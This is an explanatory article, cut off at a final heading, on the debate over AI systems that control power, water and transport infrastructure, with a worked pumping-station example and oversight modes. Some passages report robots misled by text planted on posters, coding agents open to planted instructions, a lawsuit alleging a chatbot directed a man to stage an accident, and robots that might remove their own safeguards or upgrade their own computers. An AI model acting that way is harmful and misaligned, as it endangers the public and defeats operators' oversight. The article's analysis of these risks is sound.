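# The public debate on governing AI that acts on power, water and transport systems

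## How AI models come to act on physical infrastructure

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses its surroundings and acts on them through a machine, such as a robot arm, a drone or a car. The companies that sell it usually call it "physical AI". It belongs to a wider class of AI systems with physical agency, the ability to change something in the physical world without a person carrying out the action. Until recently, the best-known AI systems had no physical agency. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from huge amounts of text and answers in text, and the reader decides whether to act on the answer.

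Developers now connect models to robots, vehicles and control equipment, including some in power, water and transport systems. Governments, engineers and researchers disagree about whether rules made for language models will work for these systems, and about which risks change when a model can move physical things. This debate is separate from the one about how much electricity AI data centres consume. It is hard to follow without some knowledge of how equipment such as a pump is controlled.

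### One command in a pumping station

The Engineer's *Keeping a level head* describes a water pumping station that supplies a mainly residential area with six variable-speed pumps, rated from 130 to 630 kilowatts. Without regulation, a tank could run dry or, more probably, overflow and flood nearby roads.

Regulating a water level requires a control loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the loop's parts. A sensor measures a physical property, in this case the water level, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a set point, the value the operators want, and calculates a command. An actuator, such as a motor, valve, pump or circuit breaker, turns the command into a physical change. The level changes, the sensor measures it again, and the loop repeats.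 Each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes.

*Introduction to Wastewater Treatment Works and Pumping Station*, a training text from Instrumentation Tools, describes the simplest version. A controller switches on a pump to empty a tank when the water rises to one set point, the start level, and switches it off when the water falls below another, the stop level. The operator monitors this on a screen and can normally enter new set points there. Suppose the tank is five metres deep and someone changes the start level from three metres to six. The pump never starts and the tank overflows, even though nobody has touched the pump or sent it a command.

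Engineers guard against some of these mistakes with an interlock, a separate, simple mechanism that blocks a dangerous action whatever the main controller commands. An interlock covers only the hazard its designer thought of. The pump in the training text has a low-level switch that would limit the harm if the stop level were set too low, but guarding against a start level set too high would take another device near the top of the tank.

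This work belongs to functional safety, the engineering discipline that keeps equipment from causing physical harm when a part fails. Refineries, chemical works and nuclear plants often also install a safety instrumented system, a set of sensors, logic and actuators used only to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. Engineers used to keep these systems physically separate from the ordinary controls, but NIST notes that some modern designs let the two communicate.

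### Operational technology and its levels

The computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment are called operational technology (OT), as distinct from office computing. An office can restart a frozen server, but a plant often cannot restart a controller in the middle of a process, and its operators plan outages days or weeks ahead. According to NIST, OT components last 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, compared with three to five years for office components. Plant staff worry first about human safety and then about the process, whereas office staff worry first about data.

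Operational technology (OT) used to be isolated, with its own hardware and communication protocols. Owners have since linked much of it to their business networks and moved it onto ordinary computers and operating systems. This is why a model running in an office or a distant data centre might have a path to a pump.

The Purdue model is the usual way to map these paths. It sorts a company's devices and networks by how far they are from the physical process. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) uses the model to show where AI might fit in. This joint guidance comes from nine security agencies in seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). At a water company, the levels look roughly like this.

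| Level | What it contains | In a water company | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Level gauge, pump motor, valve | Source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate one process | The controller that switches the pump on and off | Lightweight models that spot anomalies, balance loads or keep a known safe state |
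| 2: local supervision | Operator screens and supervisory software | The screen for changing a set point | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to the operator |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems that log and manage a whole site | The archive of past levels and flows | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office computing | Planning, purchasing, billing | Language models and AI agents for business processes, threat detection |

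Predictive models, which learn from sensor data to forecast values or flag anomalies, are mostly used at levels 0 to 3. CISA places language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. CISA describes typical and potential uses and does not count installations.

A model's level is also only a rough guide to what it can affect. Much of the supervisory software at level 2 is called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). In one of NIST's examples, a SCADA control centre polls remote sites every few seconds or every minute and sends them new set points as needed. In another, a rail control centre can order a train to stop before it enters a flooded stretch of track. Control loops also nest: the result of one loop becomes the set point of the loop below it, so a number someone chooses two levels up can determine the speed of a motor.

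### Three routes from a model to a machine

A model can affect equipment by advising an operator, by acting as a software agent with access to a control system, or by driving a robot or vehicle.

An AI model that only gives advice shows its output to people, who decide what to do. CISA gives the hypothetical example of a company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days in advance. Staff read the warning and decide when to repair the generator. The model may be wrong, and the staff may be wrong to trust it, but it has no physical agency because people make the change.

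An AI agent is a system that uses a model to choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. Suppose a water company gave one an account on its SCADA software and told it to cut the electricity bill. The agent could read the tank levels, work out that pumping at night is cheaper, and write new start and stop levels into the controller. CISA distinguishes "passive" AI, which recommends, from "active" AI, which directly influences control, but it names no plant that runs an active agent. In *AI Moves into the Real World*, an essay from the think tank Big Innovation Centre, Birgitte Andersen writes that agents in industry already issue work orders and trigger processes, but she gives no examples. A work order sends a technician, who can look at the pump and refuse to do the job, whereas a triggered process may run without any human involvement.

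A robot or vehicle has its own sensors and actuators, so it needs no connection to the plant's control system. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) gives turning a valve as an example of a task such a robot might have to do. Most of the infrastructure work the paper describes is inspection, with drones checking transmission towers, crawling robots checking water systems, and underwater vehicles examining equipment on the seabed. The main exceptions are autonomous ships and road vehicles, which do the transporting themselves.

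The protections that apply depend on how an AI model reaches the equipment. A firewall between the office network and the pump controller may keep out a software agent, but it does not stop a robot from turning the valve by hand. A low-level switch, which stops the pump when the water drops too low, works in either case.

People in the debate often use two phrases to describe how closely agents and robots are supervised. A system has a "human in the loop" if a person must approve each action before it happens, and a "human on the loop" if it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. An agent that waits for approval of every new set point is close to an adviser, except that the software itself makes the approved change.

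### From text to movement

Ordinary factory robots repeat movements set by a programmer, without using a language model. If a part is missing, the arm still tries to pick it up unless someone has fitted a sensor and written a rule for that case.

A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), adds it to the text so far, and predicts again. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and an instruction, such as "close the red valve", and outputs robot movements. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a study of risks and policy, describes the method as next-token prediction applied to control, with visual and linguistic tokens in one sequence. In the simplest designs, some tokens stand for small motions, such as two centimetres forward or a slight turn of the wrist. The robot makes the motion, the camera takes a new picture, and the model predicts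 the next motion.

No programmer has written down the arm's path to the red valve, and the model may be able to operate a valve in a place it has never seen. This also means that nobody can read through a program beforehand to find out what the arm will do. An engineer has to test the model on many scenes and judge from the results.

### Why a body is not the test

Perlo and colleagues sort the field with a diagram of two overlapping circles. One contains classical robots, such as articulated arms and gantries, which have bodies but little autonomy. The other contains "agentic AI", their term for software that acts towards goals, which is autonomous but usually has no body. Embodied AI is the overlap. They acknowledge that the term "embodied AI" is partly a marketing device to set recent products apart from older robotics.

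The diagram works well enough for a warehouse. In a pumping station, it classes an agent that changes the water level at which the pump starts as software, alongside virtual assistants, although that agent can flood a road. Counting the station as the agent's body, with the level gauge as an eye and the pump as a hand, would make every plant with a control network a body, and the word would no longer distinguish robots from anything else. It seems more useful to ask what a system can change and whether a person has to act before the change happens. By that test, the pump agent has physical agency. So does a humanoid robot that greets visitors in the lobby, though very little of what it can do affects the water supply.

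Existing definitions of AI already include systems that affect the physical world, whether or not they are robots. The definition in US law, which CISA adopts, covers systems whose outputs influence "real or virtual environments". An opinion article in Fair Observer points out that the definition used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also covers physical environments.

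### What counts as critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure is the set of systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy. Some writers call these systems national lifelines. Many other machines that act on the physical world, such as robot lawnmowers, could fail without national consequences.

In law the boundary is more particular. The European Union (2022), in its Critical Entities Resilience Directive, counts any asset, facility, equipment, network or system, or part of one, that is necessary for an essential service. A European Parliament summary lists the eleven sectors that the directive covers:

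- energy
- transport
- banking
- financial market infrastructure
- health
- drinking water
- waste water
- digital infrastructure
- public administration
- space
- food production, processing and distribution

The European Union wrote the directive to cover all hazards, natural or man-made, accidental or intentional, rather than AI in particular. A waterworks or bakery in a listed sector counts as critical only if its member state identifies it as such. In September 2025, when the European Commission issued guidelines for identifying critical entities, most governments had yet to implement the directive, as Agence Europe reported in *Critical infrastructures; Commission publishes guidelines to help Member States implement 2022 directive*.

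Other countries define critical infrastructure differently. The US list has sixteen sectors, with separate entries for dams, chemicals, nuclear facilities and critical manufacturing. NIST finds operational technology in all sixteen. Robots are less evenly spread. Among the sectors on the EU's list, Sharma and Pursiainen see limited use of robots in banking, finance and public administration, mainly for guarding premises, and growing use in the other eight.

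Infrastructure also fails in ways that a single machine does not. In a cascading failure, one part overloads or disables others, which can then do the same to more parts. NIST gives the example of a power grid that loses the microwave link its SCADA system needs to monitor and control it. A large generator then goes offline and a substation loses power. The imbalance spreads into a wide blackout, which may also stop water treatment and pipelines. In a common-cause failure, many units fail at once for the same reason. If a water company installs the same faulty software update at forty pumping stations, all forty can fail on the same morning without damage passing between them.

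### From chatbots to machines

Perlo and colleagues reported that in 2025 robots completed half-marathons and unpacked groceries with little prior context. They thought vision-language-action models might bring robotics a "ChatGPT moment", a sharp jump in both capability and public awareness, but observed that hardware good enough to use the models was arriving only slowly. The nine agencies published their guidance on AI in operational technology in December 2025, and Sharma and Pursiainen's paper on embodied AI in infrastructure followed in 2026.

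The evidence that the wider public has followed is weaker, and it comes from people who want that to happen. In the Fair Observer article, a writer with more than 41 years in music and the creative industries complains that debate about AI "often begins with a screen", with chatbots, synthetic images and copyright, while AI is "gaining a body". The writer's background at least suggests that the subject has reached people outside engineering. Big Innovation Centre's essay, which draws on a roundtable of a parliamentary group on AI in London, describes a similar move from language systems to systems that act. Neither piece measures news coverage or public opinion, so they give only an impression of the size of the shift.

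The people in the debate come from fields that until recently had little to do with one another. Security agencies and standards bodies write guidance, and legislators in Brussels, Washington and London write or consider rules. Companies that build AI models and robots also take part, along with vendors of control equipment and owners of the plants that would use it. The oil company BP and several cybersecurity firms contributed to the nine agencies' document. Academics come from AI policy, robotics and crisis studies. Think tanks and commentators write for a general audience, and some of them also speak for the workers, patients and passers-by who would share space with the machines.

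## The arguments about which risks change when a model can act physically

Most people in this debate accept that a model connected to a machine can do harm that a chatbot cannot do directly. They disagree about how many of the risks are new and how many are old risks with a new cause. So far they have argued mainly from mechanisms and examples, which can show how a harm might happen but not how often it will.

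### Two lists of risks

Perlo and colleagues sort the risks of embodied AI into four groups:

- Physical: deliberate harm, such as an attacker getting a robot to run into people, and accidental harm, such as a humanoid setting a full glass on a tilted table.
- Informational: loss of privacy, and misinformation.
- Economic: job losses, inequality and concentration of power.
- Social: bias, unclear liability, lack of trust, emotional attachment to robots, and wider changes in how people live and work.

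Perlo and colleagues acknowledge that many risks of AI with a body are extensions of risks that AI without one already poses. A robot can give its owner wrong information, just as a chatbot can. Privacy risks get worse because a robot, unlike a fixed security camera, carries its cameras and microphones from room to room. Perlo and colleagues see a clearer break in physical risks, since "virtual" AI does not harm anyone directly in the physical world. This is true of a chatbot, but a software agent that controls a pump can cause direct physical harm.

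Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a research organisation called Convergent Robotics, focus on machines more advanced than most robots now on sale. They worry about irreversible harm, machines that alter or copy their own hardware, a world rebuilt to suit machines, and the concentration of economic and political power. They also argue that such machines are hard to make safe because they take in images and touch as well as words, they produce movements whose safety depends on the setting, and a fleet is hard to shut off or return to an earlier version.

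Whether a risk counts as new depends on what the model is compared with. The risk of flooding a road is new compared with a chatbot, but not compared with a conventional pump controller, which can already cause a flood. The table uses both comparisons to classify nine claimed changes as inherited (already present to about the same degree), made worse, or new.

| Claimed change | Compared with a chatbot | Compared with a conventional robot or controller |
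|---|---|---|
| Harm that nobody can undo | Made worse | Inherited |
| Less time to correct an error | Made worse | Inherited |
| Deception through sensors and objects | Made worse | Made worse |
| Safety that depends on the setting | Made worse | New for general-purpose machines |
| Harder recall and shut-off | Made worse | Mostly inherited |
| Cascading failure | New | Mostly inherited |
| Common-cause failure | Made worse | Made worse |
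| Machines that alter their own hardware | New | New, and speculative |
| Concentration of power | Made worse | Made worse |

People who come from AI research tend to use the first comparison and engineers the second, which explains some of the disagreement.

### Harm that nobody can undo

A reader may notice a chatbot's wrong answer before acting on it, but if an AI agent controlling pumps floods a road, resetting the pumps to start at three metres does not undo the water damage to the houses.

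Alt and colleagues consider irreversibility the most dangerous property of physical AI. The harm can be immediate, as when a humanoid strikes a worker, or delayed, as when a robot hands a knife to a toddler or an automated laboratory makes and releases a hazardous compound. They say that existing safety standards cover only harm on impact. In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety research on embodied AI, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also consider irreversibility, and therefore list the ability to recover from a fault as a requirement separate from the ability to withstand one.

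An online essay, *Open questions in physical AI safety*, describes in more detail what is lost when AI acts physically. Software engineers can hold an action for approval, rehearse it on a copy of the system, log it and reverse it. Each of these safeguards has a physical counterpart, but only an approximate one. A simulator never quite matches the real machine, and a robot's log records what the robot sensed and inferred, which may be wrong.

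The contrast between reversible digital harm and irreversible physical harm is sometimes overstated. Nobody can take back a leaked medical record, and many physical actions are easy to reverse. An operator who raises a tank's set point by mistake and lowers it an hour later has done no damage if the tank had room. Irreversibility depends more on the process than on the type of AI, and conventional controllers have always been able to cause irreversible harm.

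A stronger version of the argument is that a model that can act physically no longer needs a person to carry out the harm. The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* calls this person the human bottleneck. It cites a lawsuit which alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot sent a man to a storage unit at Miami International Airport to stage a "catastrophic accident" involving a truck. The man got tired of waiting and went home. A capable robot would remove this bottleneck, although the institute concedes that it would be easier for today's AI to persuade a person than to do the job with a robot. An agent with write access to a control system can cause physical harm without using a person or a robot.

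### Less time to correct an error

*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small mistake grows as a robot repeatedly looks, decides and moves. Suppose the camera places an object slightly too far to the left. The vision software rarely passes on how uncertain its estimate is, so the planning software treats the estimate as fact and the arm moves at full speed. The next decision then starts from the wrong position. No single part has failed badly, but a more cautious system would have slowed down or looked again.

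A reviewer can delay an email for as long as necessary but, as *Open questions in physical AI safety* points out, nobody can pause a falling load for review. Any safeguard therefore has to be in place beforehand and work without human approval. Fair Observer makes the same point to a general audience, arguing that if a machine acts faster than a person can respond, its designers should not pretend that supervision is enough.

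The time available to prevent harm varies widely between machines. A hypothetical robotic arm moving at one metre a second would reach a worker half a metre away in half a second. A hypothetical tank with two metres of spare depth, filling at ten centimetres an hour, would take twenty hours to overflow. Problems develop quickly in power grids and slowly in much of the water system, so an argument about reaction times that is convincing for one may be weak for the other.

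Engineers have long worked with control loops that run too fast for an operator to approve each cycle. But conventional loops follow fixed rules, so an engineer can work out beforehand how they will respond to a given reading. A learned model's response is harder to predict, and the engineer has just as little time to intervene.

### Deception through sensors and objects

A chatbot that only answers questions can be misled by what someone types. A robot can also be misled by what is in front of its camera, which strangers can change without touching its software.

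Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, reviewed more than 500 papers and organised them around the idea that every added capability gives an attacker another way in. An attacker can fool a face-recognition lock only through its camera, but can also use misleading language on a museum guide robot that holds conversations. Self-driving cars add route planning as a target, and humanoids add control of arms and hands. Small marks on a stop sign may lead a car to misread it, and the planning software then works from the misreading.

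A vision-language-action model may follow an instruction on a poster, which a conventional pump controller cannot read. Alt and colleagues cite trials in which text on posters and bags misled real robots. Ma and colleagues add that such tricks may keep working after a software update, because the object is still there. Attacks can also be digital. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who edits warning signs out of the pictures a robot sends to a remote server.

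Accidents and attacks also become harder to tell apart. Feng and colleagues give the example of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. An attacker's laser pulse and a chance reflection can produce the same false reading, and either may cause the vehicle to crash. Engineers have traditionally assigned safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from attackers) to separate teams.

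Language models that read web pages and emails already face hidden instructions, so the basic weakness is not new to models that act physically. Deception in the physical world also reaches fewer systems, because a doctored sign affects only the vehicles that pass it, while a poisoned web page can affect any model that reads it, anywhere. The two kinds of attack can overlap because coding agents now control robot arms. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) notes that these agents bring channels for planted instructions that other robot software lacks.

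In a waterworks, the more likely problem is a false gauge reading, which could mislead both an AI agent and a thirty-year-old control system. The agent might do better by noticing that the pump's power consumption does not match the level on the gauge, or it might invent an explanation for the mismatch and carry on.

### Safety that depends on the setting

Sinha and colleagues observe that turning off a building's electricity is safe only during scheduled maintenance. The switch, the movement and the instruction are the same whether or not maintenance is scheduled.

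Traditional robot safety has a formal definition. Engineers describe the robot and its surroundings as a state, a set of numbers such as positions and speeds. They mark some states as unsafe, such as any in which the arm overlaps a person, and the system is safe if it never enters one of them. Decades of mathematical work have built on this definition, including methods that compute which states a machine could reach and methods that block any command that would lead to an unsafe state. Engineers use these methods in vehicles, drones and space robots.

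The method requires someone to define the boundary. Sinha and colleagues list things a household robot should not do: serve peanuts to someone with an allergy, hand an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, leave a blanket on a space heater, or mix bleach with ammonia when told to clean the kitchen. Nobody could identify these dangers from positions and speeds, or list all the others like them. The harm may also come long after the action, which makes it harder to trace.

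Sometimes even a perfect view of the scene would not be enough to judge whether force is justified. *Open questions in physical AI safety* uses the example of cardiopulmonary resuscitation, in which a rescuer may break a patient's ribs. In other circumstances, the same force and fracture would be an assault. The difference depends on the rescuer's purpose and what would have happened to the patient without help, and no sensor measures either.

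In infrastructure, the risk of an action can depend on when it is taken. If an agent raises the start level in the five-metre tank from three metres to four, the change saves some electricity in a dry week but uses up half of the spare room on the night before a storm. A simple check that the new level is within the allowed range would accept it in both cases.

Chatbots need context to judge some requests, since a teacher and a poisoner may ask the same chemistry question. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* describes the work of University of Pennsylvania researchers who argue that understanding context matters for robots in ways that go far beyond the effort to make chatbots follow human values. They say that effort has focused almost entirely on systems that cannot touch anything.

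*Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) proposes that experts who know the legal, social and operational setting list the incidents that might occur there, then decide what a robot should and should not do. This looks feasible at a pumping station, where the equipment stays put and the staff know how storms affect it, but much less so for a general-purpose robot, which is sold mainly on its ability to work in places its maker has never seen.

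### Recall and shut-off

When the developer of a chatbot finds a dangerous flaw, it can usually replace the model for every user on its own servers. A company with robots in warehouses, hospitals and homes may have to send somebody to each robot. Alt and colleagues argue that this limits how fast anyone can intervene. The company could keep all its robots online to update them remotely, but that would give attackers a permanent way in and raise privacy concerns.

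The Physical AI Safety Institute expects the problem to grow as robot makers, like makers of self-driving cars before them, move computing onto the machine itself to avoid delays and dropped connections. An owner who holds the model can also retrain it to remove its safeguards. Sinha and colleagues instead describe a model that is too large to fit on the robot and runs in the cloud. The two accounts probably fit different machines. A robot that depends on the cloud is easy to cut off, but an attacker can interfere with its connection. A robot that carries its own model avoids that risk but is harder to recall.

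A chatbot that does nothing is harmless, but stopping a model that controls physical equipment may itself be dangerous. *Open questions in physical AI safety* notes that a drone that halts falls out of the sky. Switching off the controller at a pumping station during heavy rain is safe only if something else takes over the pumps.

Plant engineers are familiar with all of this, since they cannot restart equipment whenever they like. Robots are easier to stop than software in one respect, because a person standing nearby can press a stop button or cut the power. Some language models are also harder to recall than any robot, because nobody can collect the copies once a developer has published a model for download.

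### Cascading failure

Writers on embodied AI use "cascade" in two senses. Li and colleagues mostly mean an error that travels through one machine, from a misread sign to a bad plan to a collision. People who write about infrastructure mean a failure that spreads from one system to another. Evidence for the first kind of cascade is of little use in judging the risk of the second.

The argument for the second sort often relies on analogy. *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem*, a column in the homeland-security publication HSToday, uses the Texas power crisis of 2021 as an example. It says that AI was not the central cause, but that it is "easy to imagine" poorly tested models making such a crisis worse. Being easy to imagine isn't much evidence that this would happen.

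A better argument is that machines can affect one another without communicating. *Open questions in physical AI safety* describes one robot shifting a load, which changes what a second robot sees and therefore what it does. No message passes between them, so no log records the connection. Ma and colleagues make the related point that decisions can each be safe but add up to something unsafe. In infrastructure, for example, hundreds of water companies might install agents to cut their electricity bills, and every agent might find that power is cheapest at two in the morning. Each decision to pump then would be sensible, but together the pumps would create a surge in demand at an hour when the grid operator does not expect one.

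GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that an AI-enabled attack would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage. That is ten thousand times more disruption than any grid cyberattack on record. The gap is a strong reason to doubt casual talk of national collapse, but a weaker reason to dismiss cascading failures in general, because the comparison covers only past cyberattacks, and storms and equipment faults have caused far larger blackouts. A failure could also do much less than $100 billion in damage and still leave a city without water.

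### Common-cause failure and a worked example

Machines that share one model can make the same mistake at the same moment. *Open questions in physical AI safety* argues that this is more dangerous than robots getting in each other's way, because the machines don't need to interact for it to happen. The following arithmetic uses illustrative figures to show why this matters.

Suppose an AI controller adjusts the pumps at a station every five minutes, or 105,120 times a year. If one adjustment in 10,000 is wrong, the station gets about 10.5 wrong adjustments a year. If an interlock stops 99% of them, one reaches the equipment about every nine and a half years, so staff at the station might never see one.

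A company with 200 such stations would see about 21 a year, or one every 17 days. (They would not all cause floods. The controller gets another chance five minutes later, and few tanks overflow in five minutes.)

This average does not account for when errors happen. If errors at different stations are independent, the chance that a given station has an unstopped error in a given five-minute period is 1/10,000 × 1/100, or one in a million. The 200 stations form 19,900 pairs, so two stations would fail in the same five minutes about once in 480 years, and the company could reasonably manage with one emergency crew.

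Now suppose all 200 stations run the same model, and every error comes from something they all receive, such as a bad weather forecast or a faulty update. Each of the 10.5 wrong actions a year then happens at every station at once. If the interlocks still work independently, they stop 99% of the errors, and an average of two stations fail each time. Two or more stations fail together about six times a year.

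The interlocks may share a weakness too, because the company probably bought them all from one supplier to guard against the same list of hazards. In the extreme case, they stop 99% of the shared errors at every station, while the remaining 1% get through at every station.

| What the 200 stations share | Average errors reaching equipment | How they arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 a year | One station at a time, about every 17 days |
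| The model's faults | 21 a year | About 10.5 episodes a year, averaging two stations each |
| The model's faults and the interlocks' blind spot | 21 a year | All 200 stations at once, about every nine and a half years |

The average is the same in every row. On this arithmetic, the number of errors grows exactly in step with the number of stations, so the claim in *Open questions in physical AI safety* that collective risk grows faster than the fleet is not true of the number of errors. The worst day does get worse. The company can send a crew to one flooded street every 17 days, but it does not have 200 crews to send on the same day. If a vendor reports only an error rate, the company cannot tell which row it is in.

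Real stations would fall somewhere between these extremes. Their pumps and rainfall differ, so the same input seldom reaches all of them. Conventional controllers share software too, and a bad update could stop them all without any AI. Sharing a model also lets the developer correct a fault once for everybody. But a shared fault is harder to find beforehand in a learned model, because engineers cannot read the model line by line.

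### Machines that alter their own hardware

An interlock protects a plant because the main controller cannot reach it. A robot with hands might be able to.

Alt and colleagues argue that a robot with access to its own body could physically remove its safeguards, which would make any safety device mounted on it much less reliable. In the most extreme version of this argument, robots build and maintain other robots, including copies of themselves, and the process speeds up until no one can control it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a robot with difficult tasks might try to upgrade its own computer without any malice, because more computing power helps with almost any task.

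The obvious objection to warnings about self-replicating robots is that robots are still clumsy. Physical AI Safety Institute reports that current robot models typically succeed at 80% to 90% of tasks in controlled tests, and says that households would not accept machines that fail so often. Robots with this failure rate are far from being able to rebuild themselves. Self-replication would also require factories, materials and supply chains, which all currently depend on people.

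A modest version of the argument is that physical access creates new ways to make mistakes. A maintenance robot that can open a cabinet and replace a sensor can also disconnect one by mistake. A software agent might pose a similar risk by changing a safety setting, if the plant's safety system communicates with its ordinary controls. A lock on the cabinet would help a good deal with the first risk, and a physically separate network would do the same for the second.

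### Economic and political power

People who fear that AI will concentrate power usually have in mind whoever owns the best models. Alt and colleagues argue that robots would concentrate power further, because a fleet also needs factories, suppliers and repair centres, which only a few very large companies can afford. Perlo and colleagues add that human strength and energy limit how much food people can grow and how much shelter they can build, so whoever owns machines that remove this limit controls something everyone needs. They observe that the economic danger comes from robots working too well, whereas most safety rules deal with products that fail.

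The political argument is that military automation could make coups easier. A coup has always needed many people willing to carry it out, and any of them might refuse. Alt and colleagues think a sufficiently automated military could reduce the number who must agree from thousands to a few at the top. The Physical AI Safety Institute adds that a group controlling many capable robots would be very hard to remove.

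Alt and colleagues also worry about a slower change. Warehouses and ports have already been rearranged around machines. If other places follow, people may no longer be able to run them by hand, partly because the operators have lost the skill. Alt and colleagues compare this to cities built for cars, which planners are now struggling to change back.

These arguments involve more steps than any others in the debate, and every step depends on robots becoming both capable and common. The cost of factories could also reduce the risks by keeping the spread of robots slow enough for governments to respond. For infrastructure, a nearer concern is dependence on a few model suppliers. Water companies are often local monopolies already, but there are many of them. If most came to depend on the same two or three models, the suppliers would have a say in running systems that no single company controls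 today.

### How much of this is new

Sceptics can cite concessions from the other side. Perlo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have studied robot safety for decades, and they call "embodied AI" partly a marketing term. Control Engineering's *How to create a physical AI security, safety framework* also describes "physical AI" as a term that the chip maker Nvidia has promoted heavily. Some of the people warning about physical AI benefit if it looks like a new field. The Physical AI Safety Institute asks readers for donations, and Alt and colleagues are looking for collaborators. These interests are a reason to check their claims that something is new, though they don't make the claims wrong.

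The older discipline has achieved a lot. Feng and colleagues trace it from functional safety standards, which grade how reliably a protective function must work, to later standards that limit the force and pressure a robot may exert on a human body. Much of this protection, like the low-level switch on a pump, doesn't depend on what controls the machine. Even *Open questions in physical AI safety* treats preventing collisions and excessive force as a solved problem.

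The disagreement is over how far those methods apply. The same essay notes that the main standards assume equipment responds predictably, and that there is no accepted way to certify a learned controller under them. Alt and colleagues add that the standards mostly aim to prevent hard contact, so factories keep many robots behind fences, but a robot that cooks or nurses has to touch things. James (2026) reported that Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has written a book on the subject, told a conference that "everyone is struggling" with how to design such systems and judge their safety. The abstract of another Koopman talk, Digital Futures' *Re-imagining safety engineering for embodied AI systems*, refers to a "huge disruption" to safety engineering.

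Sceptics can also point out that robots spread slowly. A developer can release a new language model to millions of people in a day, but somebody has to build, ship and repair every robot. That gives regulators time to respond, at least for robots.

There is less time with software agents, which can reach equipment through existing networks. Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that autonomous cyberweapons, which need no body, create a credible path to catastrophe. In Axios' *The Big One* (2026), Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, raised the possibility that a state that had broken into food or water systems could accidentally cause an outage if it lost control of an AI agent. US officials cited in Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) say hackers are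 already using an AI-generated script against a device common in infrastructure.

Attacks on critical infrastructure are difficult. BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable critical infrastructure collapse*, which is mostly a warning, explains that an attacker has to get past several layers of defence and then understand the physical process well enough to overload a generator or disable a safety valve. States with large budgets have spent months or years on this and often failed. But a water company that installs an AI agent to save electricity gives it the working account, the connection to the pumps and the description of how the station operates that an attacker would have spent months trying to get.

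## The argument over how much authority to leave with people

A water company that gives an AI agent access to its pumps has to decide which changes the agent may make by itself. One side in the debate holds that a person should approve every high-consequence action before an AI model takes it. The other side replies that some protective actions have to happen faster than a person can decide.

An opinion article in Observer uses the example of a police robot that finds someone lying on the pavement at three in the morning to argue for human approval. The person might be drunk, unconscious or the victim of an assault, and each case needs a different response even though the camera could record the same image. The article argues that people should make such decisions because language models have no grounded understanding of the physical world and so make confident errors, and because somebody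 accountable should make the final judgement. The need for accountability would remain even if a model never made a mistake, but the concern about errors may weaken as models improve. The article partly accepts this by comparing the robots to self-driving cars, which regulators expected to prove safer than human drivers.

Opponents of a strict rule that a person must approve every high-consequence action mainly cite power grids. When a grid runs short of power, automatic equipment cuts off whole districts without human approval, because waiting could bring down the rest of the grid. The rule would forbid this.

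Supporters of approval can answer that people did approve the cut, when they chose the conditions for it and the districts that would lose power. But this answer holds only because the rule is simple and fixed. Approving a learned model in advance means accepting behaviour that nobody has seen. So the need for speed is a good argument for automation but a much weaker one for AI.

### Four modes of oversight

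Sharma and Pursiainen propose dividing authority by task. They describe four modes of oversight, which the table applies to a hypothetical pumping station.

| Mode | What the person does | Tasks it suits | At a pumping station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Nothing in routine operation; designers build in limits and a fallback | Balancing electrical load within milliseconds, stopping an electrical cascade | AI adjusts pump speed from second to second |
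| Human on the loop | Watches, and can interrupt or take over | Steady operation, predictive maintenance | AI moves pumping to cheaper hours while an operator watches the levels |
| Human in the loop | Approves each action before it happens | Restoring service, reconfiguring a network | AI proposes the order for restarting pumps after a power cut, and an operator approves each step |
| Human in command | Sets goals, safety limits and the thresholds for calling in people | Crises and disaster recovery | Managers decide which streets to protect when a storm exceeds the pumps' capacity |

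The proposal, called bounded autonomy, would let an AI system act by itself only within limits that depend on the task and on how bad an error would be. Health care robots would need human approval by default, because errors can kill. Robots in water and farming would do routine work under supervision but need approval when safety or supply is at stake. Robots in space would get the most freedom, since people often cannot reach them and messages arrive late.

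One plant may use several modes at once and switch between them as conditions change. But people have to set the thresholds for switching beforehand, and a crisis that nobody foresaw may not cross any of them, which would leave the AI in a mode meant for normal conditions.

### Why crises are the hard case

Sharma and Pursiainen would limit AI autonomy mainly because crises go beyond what a model was trained on. Past data cover ordinary variation well, such as the difference in water use between a weekday and a holiday, but a crisis may combine events that have never occurred together. An AI system may then do nothing, fall back on a routine, repeat what it did last time or behave erratically.

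Some participants in the debate want people to keep authority over the largest decisions during a crisis, because people can reinterpret a situation, improvise and weigh one group's safety against another's. They expect AI to be more useful before a crisis, in spotting risks, and afterwards, in learning from it.

Sharma and Pursiainen conclude that neither people nor AI is sufficient alone. They acknowledge that people under stress make more misjudgements, attend to fewer things and tolerate less complexity. They draw on crisis research and did not test operators and AI systems in the same emergency, so their argument gives a reason for caution but doesn't show which would do better.

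### How fast a grid has to respond

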